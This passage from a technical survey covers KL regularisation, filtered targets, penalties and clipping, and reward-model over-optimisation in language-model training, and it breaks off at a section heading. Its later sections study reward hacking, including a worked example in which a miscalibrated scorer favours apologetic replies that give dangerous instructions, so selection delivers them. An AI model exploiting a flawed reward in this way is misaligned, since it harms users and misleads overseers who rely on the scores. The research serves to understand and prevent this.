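To reach 90%, β must be 0.23 for a model that starts at 10%, and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. In the chatbot example, lowering the rate of offensive replies to one in ten thousand requires a β of about 0.19.

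Because the penalty multiplies the odds instead of setting a fixed rate, the forecast depends on the base rate for each prompt. If a provocative prompt draws an offensive reply half the time, β = 0.5 still leaves a rate of 12%. An overall rate of 2% might arise because 4% of prompts are like this one and the rest never draw an offensive reply. The predicted average after training is then 0.48%, not the 0.28% calculated from the overall rate. A forecast from the average rate alone can therefore be too optimistic, and it is least reliable for provocative prompts, which are developers' main concern.

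### Resetting and moving the reference

As with identity preference optimization, these limits hold only while the reference model stays frozen. Suppose developers instead train to the optimum, make the result the new reference, and train again with the same reward. The first round multiplies each answer's probability by e^(s(y)/β), before rescaling, and the second round multiplies it by the same factor again. After n rounds the model is proportional to

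r(y) e^(n·s(y)/β).

Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore give the same model as one round at β = 0.1, with offensive replies at about one in a million. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 reduce offensive replies to about one in 24 billion. In Bayesian terms, the developers have then counted the same evidence ten times. If they keep adding rounds forever, no reachable model is optimal, so the series of bounded objectives becomes open-ended.

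With only two reward levels, the result is still fairly harmless in theory, since the inoffensive replies all have the same reward and keep their relative proportions. Real scorers, however, give graded rewards. If a scorer rates one polite reply just 0.01 above another, one round at β = 0.5 changes the odds between them by only 2%, but 500 rounds change the odds by a factor of about 22,000, which nearly eliminates the lower-scored reply.

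Some researchers move the reference continuously. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the model's weights, an idea that earlier work on preference training had explored. After a training step, the anchor's weights become

θ_anchor ← m θ_anchor + (1 − m) θ,

where θ stands for the current model's weights and m is a number just below 1. The anchor follows the model with a delay. Zhang and Ba approximate the KL penalty as a quadratic function of the distance between the two. If the reward keeps pushing with a constant gradient g in some direction, their equations imply that this distance settles at

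ηg / (1 − m + ηβλ),

where η is the step size and λ measures how sharply the KL divergence curves in that direction. The distance is stable as long as ηβλ stays below 1 + m.

The model keeps moving after its distance from the anchor settles, because the anchor is moving too. The same equations imply that it continues at a fraction (1 − m)/(1 − m + ηβλ) of the speed it would have without a penalty. This fraction is zero for a frozen anchor (m = 1) and 10% when m = 0.99 and ηβλ = 0.09. A moving-average anchor therefore limits how fast the model departs from its starting point, but not how far it goes. The distance is limited only if the push from the reward fades, as it does when the model answers every training question correctly.

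The extra freedom of a moving anchor seems to help on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Replacing the frozen anchor with a moving one raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%, and also increased the number of problems the model solved when allowed 16 attempts. The same change improved a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search engine from 31.2% to 34.8%. Neither experiment tested a very long run or a reward that the model can exploit.

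### The filtered model

Rewards are often pass-or-fail, as when a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a classifier labels a reply as harmful or harmless. Infinitely many models maximise the pass rate, and Dymetman singles out the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to outputs that pass. If the reference model gives two passing answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and passes half the time, the filtered model gives them 0.04 and 0.02.

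Among distributions that always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. That divergence is −log A, where A is the reference model's pass rate. The filtered model is also the limit of the regularised optimum p* as β goes to zero. Shrinking β would therefore seem to give perfect validity while keeping the original variety.

As the first section explained, however, every standard language model has infinite reverse KL divergence from a target that rules out bad outputs entirely. Dymetman shows that the same is true of the regularised optimum p* for every β above zero, even though its forward KL divergence from the filtered model approaches zero as β does. Standard training therefore has to use p* with a small β as its target, and the resulting objective can rank the worse of two imperfect models higher.

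His smallest example has five possible outputs, and the first three pass. The last column gives the total variation distance from the filtered model, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

| Distribution | Probabilities of the five outputs | Pass rate | Distance from filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 |
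| Spread candidate | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Concentrated candidate | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.54 |

Suppose training can reach only the two candidates. The spread candidate is almost the same as the filtered model, while the concentrated one is further from it than the reference model was. But the concentrated candidate has 0.05 more reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.22, against 0.44 for the spread candidate, so its penalty is 0.78β larger. If β is below about 0.064, the extra penalty is smaller than the extra reward, and the concentrated candidate scores higher on the objective.

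### Why training misses the target

Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the target, the easiest candidates to reach are those that concentrate probability on a few answers. A model only has to learn which token comes next at each step to repeat one valid answer, but to reproduce the filtered model it must adjust its probabilities wherever valid answers diverge. For some filters, no standard language model can do this.

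He demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens drawn from {0, 1, 2}. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as about 35% of the reference model's sequences do. The model in training sees only the previous token when it chooses the next one, so it can't see the first token when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% is on 000 alone. The total variation distance from the filtered model ends up near 0.67, although a model of the same kind can reach about 0.37.

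In the same experiment, the alternative model, which minimises forward KL to the filtered model, keeps far more variety but passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference. If this were a safety filter, a model that fails 61% of the time would be useless. A network that can't represent the target has to give up either validity or variety, and the direction of the divergence determines which.

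Training may not reach the target even when the network can represent it. When Dymetman gave the model both earlier tokens as input, training with a small β still collapsed to a few sequences, because the steep early gain in validity pushed the model toward them first. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β reduced this collapse considerably.

Standard software also changes the penalty. The derivation uses the KL divergence between whole answers, so the penalty on each token includes all the divergence that follows it. GRPO penalises each token only for its own divergence. Zhang and Ba also note that the usual estimator in GRPO has the average value of reverse KL but the average gradient of forward KL. The formula for p* therefore doesn't strictly describe what many training runs optimise. Following the theory more closely doesn't necessarily work better in practice. An earlier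 method with a moving anchor and a penalty on whole answers scored only 10.6% on Zhang and Ba's search tasks, though it may also differ from GRPO in other ways.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe another way probability can become concentrated. They group a model's attempts into strategies. A strategy is a set of attempts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, and it roughly corresponds to one method of solving a problem. They prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent one strategy from getting nearly all the probability once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

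This can happen even though all correct answers earn the same reward. For example, suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 85% of the time. The filtered model would use them in the ratio 90 to 85. But suppose training can only change how often the model uses each method, and can't separate successes from failures within a method. Then each method acts like a single answer whose reward is its success rate, 0.90 or 0.85. At β = 0.01, the optimal model uses the better method e^5, or about 148, times as often as the other.

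### Matching the filtered model directly

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman proposed in 2021 to train towards the filtered model by minimising forward KL, which stays finite. Sampling from the target is difficult, so their method samples answers from the model in training and gives each one the weight

p_f(y)/p(y) − 1,

where p_f is the filtered model. The weight is positive if the model gives a valid answer too rarely, zero if it gives it as often as the target does, and negative if it gives it too often. An invalid answer always has a weight of −1. Reward maximisation has no counterpart to the reversal, since a correct answer earns the same reward however often the model has already given it.

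To compute the weight, developers need the share of the reference model's answers that pass, which they can estimate from samples. A simpler procedure with the same target is to sample answers from the reference model, discard the ones that fail and fine-tune on the rest in the ordinary way. This wastes many samples if the pass rate is low, and the model can overfit to a fixed set of answers.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a family of divergences with a parameter α. The divergence is forward KL at α = 0 and approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. The weight becomes (p_f/p)^(1−α) − 1, with a cap of 10 for stability. The next table shows the weight for three kinds of sampled answer, before training subtracts the group average.

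| Sampled answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, ten times too rare | 9 | 2.2 | 0.002 |
| Valid, twice too common | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.001 |
| Invalid | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When α is close to 1, all valid answers have almost the same weight, so the method behaves like ordinary reward maximisation and does little to restore the rare ones.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it with 256 attempts at each of 200 other problems. Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, and coverage is the share of problems solved at least once.

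| Training | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Filtered target, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty made the model much more accurate, but it could solve a net 11 fewer problems than the original model's 173. The original model caught up with the trained one when both had 16 attempts per problem. Training also reduced the entropy of the earlier theorems and lemmas used in the model's proofs from 4.1 to 2.6, and on one problem the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

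The filtered target lets developers trade accuracy against coverage, but its advantage over a strong KL penalty is small. Compared with GRPO at β = 0.1, α = 0.25 raises accuracy by 1.3 points and coverage by three test problems. The intermediate settings look more useful. At α = 0.9, the model kept nearly all of its original coverage and most of the accuracy gain. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and small values of α are unstable without the cap. Kruszewski and colleagues caution that weaker adherence to the checker carries little risk in theorem proving but could be more worrying when the aim is to enforce a rule about behaviour.

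*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces DMPO, which builds a target distribution over each group of sampled answers instead of estimating a global one. The target is proportional to e^(reward/temperature). DMPO compares it with the model's relative preferences within the group, adjusted for length, and adds the squared difference to the GRPO loss. It uses squared error instead of forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can become enormous when the model gives an answer almost no probability.

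The experiments used optimisation puzzles, such as finding short routes, that have many acceptable solutions but few near-optimal ones. A quality score that compares solutions with near-optimal ones rose from 40.1% under GRPO to 43.9% under DMPO on text puzzles, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Mathematics improved by 2.0% and tasks outside the training domain by 2.3%. These gains in quality are only indirect evidence of variety. DMPO's target also leaves out the reference model and covers only the answers in the current group, so it can't bring back a solution that the model no longer samples.

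### How much the direction of the divergence matters

Forward KL is not always better. Researchers also use it in place of reverse KL in the penalty, where it measures the model's distance from its anchor instead of from a target. On the search tasks, Zhang and Ba got 42.3% with a forward penalty and 36.4% with a reverse one. Adding a small entropy bonus raised the reverse version to 42.5%, which suggests that entropy accounted for most of the difference. On mathematics with a smaller model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed.

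Forward KL can also cause severe forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises forward KL to the new training examples, which don't include the old behaviour. Lambert observes that forward KL might still seem safer for retaining old knowledge because it favours coverage. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one. If the two never produce the same output, the forward KL loss on new examples alone is log(1/(1 − w)) plus a constant. The loss falls as w shrinks, so training removes the old behaviour completely. Minimising reverse KL to a target that gives the old behaviour a 30% share instead brings w to 30%.

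This comparison changes the target as well as the divergence. By the paper's own formulas, forward KL to the same mixed target would also settle at 30%, and developers can achieve this by making 30% of the training examples old ones. The target therefore matters more here than the direction of the KL divergence. One of the reward-based methods the paper analyses also loses the old behaviour if its KL anchor is too weak.

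### The case for dropping the penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL term. Dymetman reports the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, where a useful answer may be very unlike anything the reference model would write. The formula for the optimum partly supports this argument. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.5 solves it only 45% of the time, even with a perfect checker. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model during training. The argument against the penalty is weaker for safety training, which usually relies on a learned scorer that the model can exploit.

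Reports conflict on what happens without the penalty. In the Lean experiment, dropping it raised accuracy by about nine points and reduced coverage by six. *SAGE* (2026) summarises work that weakened or removed the penalty and reports nearly the opposite. Models covered more solutions but often became unstable in training, exploited the reward or lost accuracy on single attempts. The summary groups removal with milder changes, such as switching to forward KL or reducing the penalty over time, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

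Training can be unstable even when the penalty is kept. Huang and colleagues trained models from two families with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a related divergence. On a set of competition problems, accuracy under every recipe improved and then dropped abruptly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and argues that the KL term only counteracts this objective and needs careful tuning. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a penalty the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL term can then keep the model near the reference without also having to prevent collapse.

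Huang and colleagues use a different balancing term. They prompt the model with four methods for each training problem and measure how much more likely each method's correct solutions have become since training began. The term is zero when all four likelihoods have grown equally, and otherwise it favours the methods that lag behind. It therefore stops pushing once the methods are balanced, but doesn't limit how much the model can improve at all of them. One model with 4 billion parameters reached 56.7% on the competition problems, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other recipes, and its accuracy did not collapse. Giving the other recipes the same prompts without the balancing term helped little or not at all.

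## Penalties, negative examples and clipping in reinforcement learning

Without a KL penalty, reward training discourages bad answers only by scoring them below good ones. That pressure may fade or continue at full strength, depending largely on whether the bad answers come from the current model or from an earlier model's stored answers.

### How a penalty lowers a probability

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, take an answer y, give it a reward s(y), and move the weights along

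A(y) × ∇ log p(y), where A(y) = s(y) − b.

The gradient ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which the answer's log-probability rises fastest. The baseline b is usually the average reward for the prompt, and A is called the advantage. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below, which makes its advantage negative. Each step with a negative advantage is a step of gradient ascent on the prediction loss, scaled by the size of A.

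Suppose that in the one-logit example the unwanted output has a reward of −1, a refusal has a reward of 0, and there is no baseline. Each time training processes the unwanted output, the push on its logit is 1 − p. If developers supply a stored copy of that output at every step, the average push is also 1 − p. If the current model writes the answers, it produces the unwanted output with probability p, so the average push is p(1 − p).

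| p | Stored answers | Answers from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for whole answers. With rewards of 1 and −1, training on stored answers maximises the log-probability of the good ones minus that of the bad ones. This quantity rises without limit as the probability of any single bad answer approaches zero. Training on fresh answers maximises the average reward, which cannot exceed 1.

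The push on fresh answers fades more slowly under GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers get the same reward, as Lambert notes. In the one-logit example with large groups, the average push becomes √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01 that is 0.10, ten times the push without the division.

Most real training lies between the two columns of the table. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that scoring a program or a web task can take minutes or hours. Developers therefore generate answers in parallel and often train on ones from a slightly older version of the model.

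### What clipping limits

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO limit how much one batch of answers can change the model. For each token they compute the ratio ρ = p/p_old, where p_old is the token's probability under the model that wrote the answer. They then maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

If ρ falls outside the range, the clip function replaces it with the nearer limit. A common value of ε is 0.2. The table applies Lambert's case-by-case account to a penalised token with A = −1.

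| Ratio | Value of the objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | −0.8 | No push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −ρ | Training lowers its probability |
| Above 1.2 | −ρ | Training lowers its probability, with no clipping |

Once the token has lost a fifth of its probability, the objective is flat and the push stops. If the token has become more likely instead, the push has no limit, because the minimum selects the worse of the clipped and unclipped values. A penalised token can become much more likely if steps on other tokens raise its probability, or if the model has changed a lot since an older version wrote the answer. If its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, the ratio and the loss are both 50, and the push on the logit is 47.5. Without the ratio, the push would never exceed 1.

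Dual clipping caps this loss when A is negative by replacing the objective with the larger of its usual value and cA, where c is a constant above 1. With c = 3 and A = −1, the loss stays at 3 for every ratio above 3, so the gradient there is zero. This prevents one token from dominating a batch, but the sample also stops lowering the token's probability, even though the token has become far too likely.

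Both kinds of clipping limit how fast a token's probability changes, but neither sets an endpoint, because p_old comes from the latest model and changes with each new batch. A token that loses a fifth of its probability in every batch is about a thousand times less likely after 31 batches. The limit is also rather loose for long answers, because it applies to each token separately. If all the tokens in a 100-token answer reach a ratio of 0.8, the whole answer becomes about five billion times less likely in a single batch.

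If developers instead train on one stored dataset and never update p_old, clipping does stop the penalty once a token's probability falls to 80% of its original value. This limit is usually too restrictive. When Le Roux and colleagues trained a model this way, PPO soon made little progress because most of the data had left the permitted range.

Lambert also describes CISPO, a variant that clips the weight on each token's gradient instead of the objective. PPO drops a token from the update once it is outside the clipping range, whereas CISPO keeps rare but important tokens in the update. For penalised tokens, however, this can remove the limit on how far training lowers their probability. If the lower limit on the weight is 0.8, a token that has already become a thousand times less likely still gets 80% of the full weight whenever training reuses that answer.

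### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how well a model can learn from penalties alone, without rewards for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model being trained wrote eight answers to each problem, and one version of the training discarded all the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

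| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and kept all of the original model's coverage on MATH, while training on correct answers alone reduced that coverage by almost six points. The AIME differences are less reliable because the contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also scored about the same on MATH in one attempt when trained only on wrong answers (94.0%) as when trained with GRPO (93.9%).

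As in gradient ascent, most of the probability taken from a penalised token goes to tokens that were already likely. Zhu and colleagues argue that this helps here because the model already ranks good alternatives highly, and because the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. The updates stop in this way only if training keeps drawing fresh samples from the model.

Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but the version that kept correct answers at a tenth of their weight did not have this problem. Problems that the model never solves may be one cause. If every answer to a problem has a reward of −1 and there is no baseline, the updates cancel on average and leave only noise. Zhu and colleagues also caution that they tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning.

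Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, varied the balance more gradually. They trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering. They divided every negative advantage by a constant δ, so values below 1 strengthened the penalties. Weak penalties made entropy collapse as the model memorised its own successes. Stronger ones raised entropy and could help a model that had become too narrow, but very strong ones blocked learning and erased skills from earlier fine-tuning. They used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and a milder 0.8 for one with 32 billion.

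The paper attributes part of the damage to the optimiser. When penalties outweigh rewards, each step slightly raises the logits of tokens the model never samples. In plain gradient descent the effect is negligible, because each logit rises in proportion to its token's tiny probability. Adam rescales the updates so that all these logits rise by the same amount, whatever the token's probability. In the smaller models, the update eventually collapsed to a single direction that was the same for every prompt and carried no information about which answers were right.

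Across these runs, higher entropy also went with less diverse output, so the high entropy that Zhu and colleagues recorded after training on mistakes is weak evidence of diversity. Their results over 256 attempts are better evidence.

Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, strengthens the penalties only when entropy falls below a target of about half its starting value. It beat the best fixed settings on a programming benchmark at every number of attempts. FADE also changes which problems get the most weight during training, so the improvement may not come mainly from the entropy rule.

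### Down-weighting stored mistakes

The evidence favours weaker penalties when a model trains on stored answers. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A copy of the model, updated only every 250 steps, wrote the answers. The researchers used no importance ratios or clipping, and varied only the baseline between runs.

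When the baseline equalled the average reward for each problem, all seven runs collapsed, losing their accuracy on training problems. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable in all seven. This small change turns weights of 1 and −1 into 1.1 and −0.9 for a problem that the older copy solves half the time. Raising the baseline above the average made runs collapse sooner.

The baseline has this effect only on stored data. With fresh answers, changing the baseline alters the updates from good and bad answers by amounts that cancel on average. These changes don't cancel when the answers are stored, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is then the same as adding a term that trains the model to imitate the older model's answers, both good and bad.

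Arnal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a separate logit for each answer, a baseline below the average leads to a stable distribution that usually covers many answers. With a baseline at or above the average, the distribution typically shrinks to a single answer. By their equations, the logit of an answer that ends with zero probability and a negative weight keeps falling at a constant rate even as the distribution stabilizes. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that, to guarantee stability, the baseline must generally be as low as the lowest reward, which removes the penalties altogether. The shift of 0.1 worked for runs of about 2,000 steps, but longer runs might therefore need a larger one.

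Lowering the baseline has only a modest advantage elsewhere. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO on stale answers. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4, though GRPO scored higher on three of the seven, including both sets of AIME problems.

*ASymPO* (2026) identifies another source of instability. If training ignores the older model's probabilities, good and bad answers can enter the loss at different scales, so their contributions no longer balance even when their advantages sum to zero.

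### Tapered weights

Le Roux and colleagues keep the penalties on bad answers but shrink them as those answers become less likely. Their method, TOPR, gives good stored answers a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight of p/p_old, capped at 1. In the one-logit example with p_old = 0.9, this weighting reduces the push at p = 0.01 from 0.99 to 0.011, close to what fresh sampling would give. They prove that the objective then has an upper bound, and that any fixed minimum weight on bad answers, however small, removes that bound. The objective still has no reachable optimum, because the push never reverses.

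The experiments tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B, using 16 stored answers to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems and no KL penalty. Untapered training improved at first and then collapsed, with most of its answers ending up in an unusable form. Direct preference optimization remained stable but scored well below TOPR. So did training on the good answers alone, which shows that including the bad answers helped. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

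TOPR worked best when good answers made up only 10% to 20% of the effective weight in the data. This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues' finding that penalties had to be slightly weaker than rewards. The most likely explanation is that their penalties stayed at full strength as an answer became rare, so the rewards had to outweigh them throughout, whereas penalties that taper off can start out strong.

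The cap at 1 mattered less than the fading. Uncapped weights of p/p_old, applied to both good and bad answers, did equally well under the default settings. They did harm only when 60% of the data was negative and the researchers had loosened a separate limit on gradient size. By the end of that run, 31% of the model's answers were unusable, compared with 12% for the original model.

With a KL penalty, training on stored mistakes can have a true endpoint. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that at the optimum, the reward minus β log(p/r) is the same for every answer, where β is the penalty's strength and p and r are the answer's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. If the baseline equals that common value, every advantage is zero and training stops, whichever model wrote the answers. They also prove that without a KL penalty,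 updates of this general type can stay at the optimum only if they weight each whole answer by its probability ratio. The variance of those weights typically grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

### From mathematics to unwanted behaviour

All these experiments used mathematics, programming or software engineering tasks, where a program can check the answer. They did not measure refusals, abuse or other safety behaviour, and there are reasons to expect different results there.

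*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers that are nearly right teach reasoning better than random wrong ones. But in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, which used stored pairs of answers, the pairs with the most similar answers did the most harm. Sampling new answers during training would probably reduce that harm, because a model that began to comply with requests it should refuse would soon produce answers that the scorer penalises.

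Zhu and colleagues note that when a learned scorer gives graded rewards, subtracting the average can turn a good score into a penalty. If a model refuses a dangerous request eight times and the scores run from 0.80 to 0.90, GRPO makes the refusals that score below the average less likely. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the penalty is about as strong as if the scores had run from 0 to 1.

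Fresh sampling can also miss unwanted behaviour that is rare but serious. Zhu and colleagues used batches of 8,192 answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every ten thousand, a batch of that size contains fewer than one on average, and many updates include no penalty for it. To push the rate lower, developers need prompts that provoke the behaviour more often, or stored examples of it.

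## Over-optimisation of imperfect rewards and how well it can be forecast

Training on fresh answers also depends on the scorer recognising bad ones. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with a curt refusal 80% of the time, refuses and points the user to help 19.9% of the time, and apologises at length before giving the instructions 0.1% of the time. The developers would value these replies at 0, 1 and −2. The scorer has learned to associate apologies with good refusals, so it scores the replies 0, 1 and 3.

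The simplest way to optimise against a scorer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and returns the one with the highest score. It does not change the model's weights. In this example, it returns a harmful reply whenever the n replies include one.

| Replies drawn | Harmful reply delivered | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.03 | 0.93 |
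| 100 | 9.5% | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.26 | −0.90 |

Up to about 20 draws, selection mainly replaces curt refusals with helpful ones. By then only about 1% of the delivered replies are curt, so further draws improve little and mostly raise the chance of a harmful reply, even though the score rises throughout. An error that affects one reply in a thousand hardly matters in the original model but dominates after strong selection.

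### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring this effect requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

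They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. OpenAI explains that best-of-n does roughly what taking the top 1/n of the answers would do, which would give a divergence of log n. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − δd) for best-of-n, and

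R(d) = d(α − δ log d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers fitted the constants α and δ to the data, and their values differ between the two methods. α sets the early gain and δ the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2δ), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/δ − 1). The formulas predict that best-of-n loses all its gains by the time the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning by the time it reaches about 7.4 times. Beyond those points, both formulas predict damage that grows without limit.

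Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the true value rises by a fixed share of any rise in the proxy, which is half when their variances are equal. This noise lowers α but can't make the true value fall. (Errors with heavier tails can do worse, as a later section explains.) The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

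Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, and δ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If α is 1, for example, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

More training data also helped, though the constants didn't follow a clean trend. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

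### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping the run early. On this evidence, a KL penalty limits how far training goes but does not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so if the penalty is too weak, training still continues past the point where the gold score peaks.

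They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on how fast the model changes seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and for the same damage. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too loose or too tight for another.

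Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements during the run. If α and δ stay constant and the distances add across rounds, k rounds of retraining raise the final gold score by δ × d × log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Those assumptions are strong, but a later analysis by Wolf and colleagues, described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), fits the general pattern. Repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

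### Preference methods follow a similar curve

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven strengths of KL regularisation. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many of the loosely constrained runs performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

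IPO, which uses a fixed margin, was less prone to the decline than DPO. It generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same setting, and the largest model trained with it hardly over-optimised. This is some of the more direct evidence that an endpoint helps.

The third loss, SLiC, falls to zero once the margin between the preferred and rejected answers reaches a set size, and stays at zero for any larger margin. SLiC therefore has reachable minima, yet it performed much like DPO. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that IPO reduces an excessive margin while SLiC leaves it alone. The other is that many pairs may never have reached SLiC's threshold, in which case it would have kept pushing their margins up for the whole run.

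Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiment. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences and began to over-optimise almost immediately. This fits the earlier results because a model trained with DPO also serves as its own reward model, so a small model is a crude reward model and also generates weaker text. The smaller models relied more on length, a simple feature of the data, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

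Developers couldn't have detected the decline from ordinary training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### How the amount of data sets the useful distance

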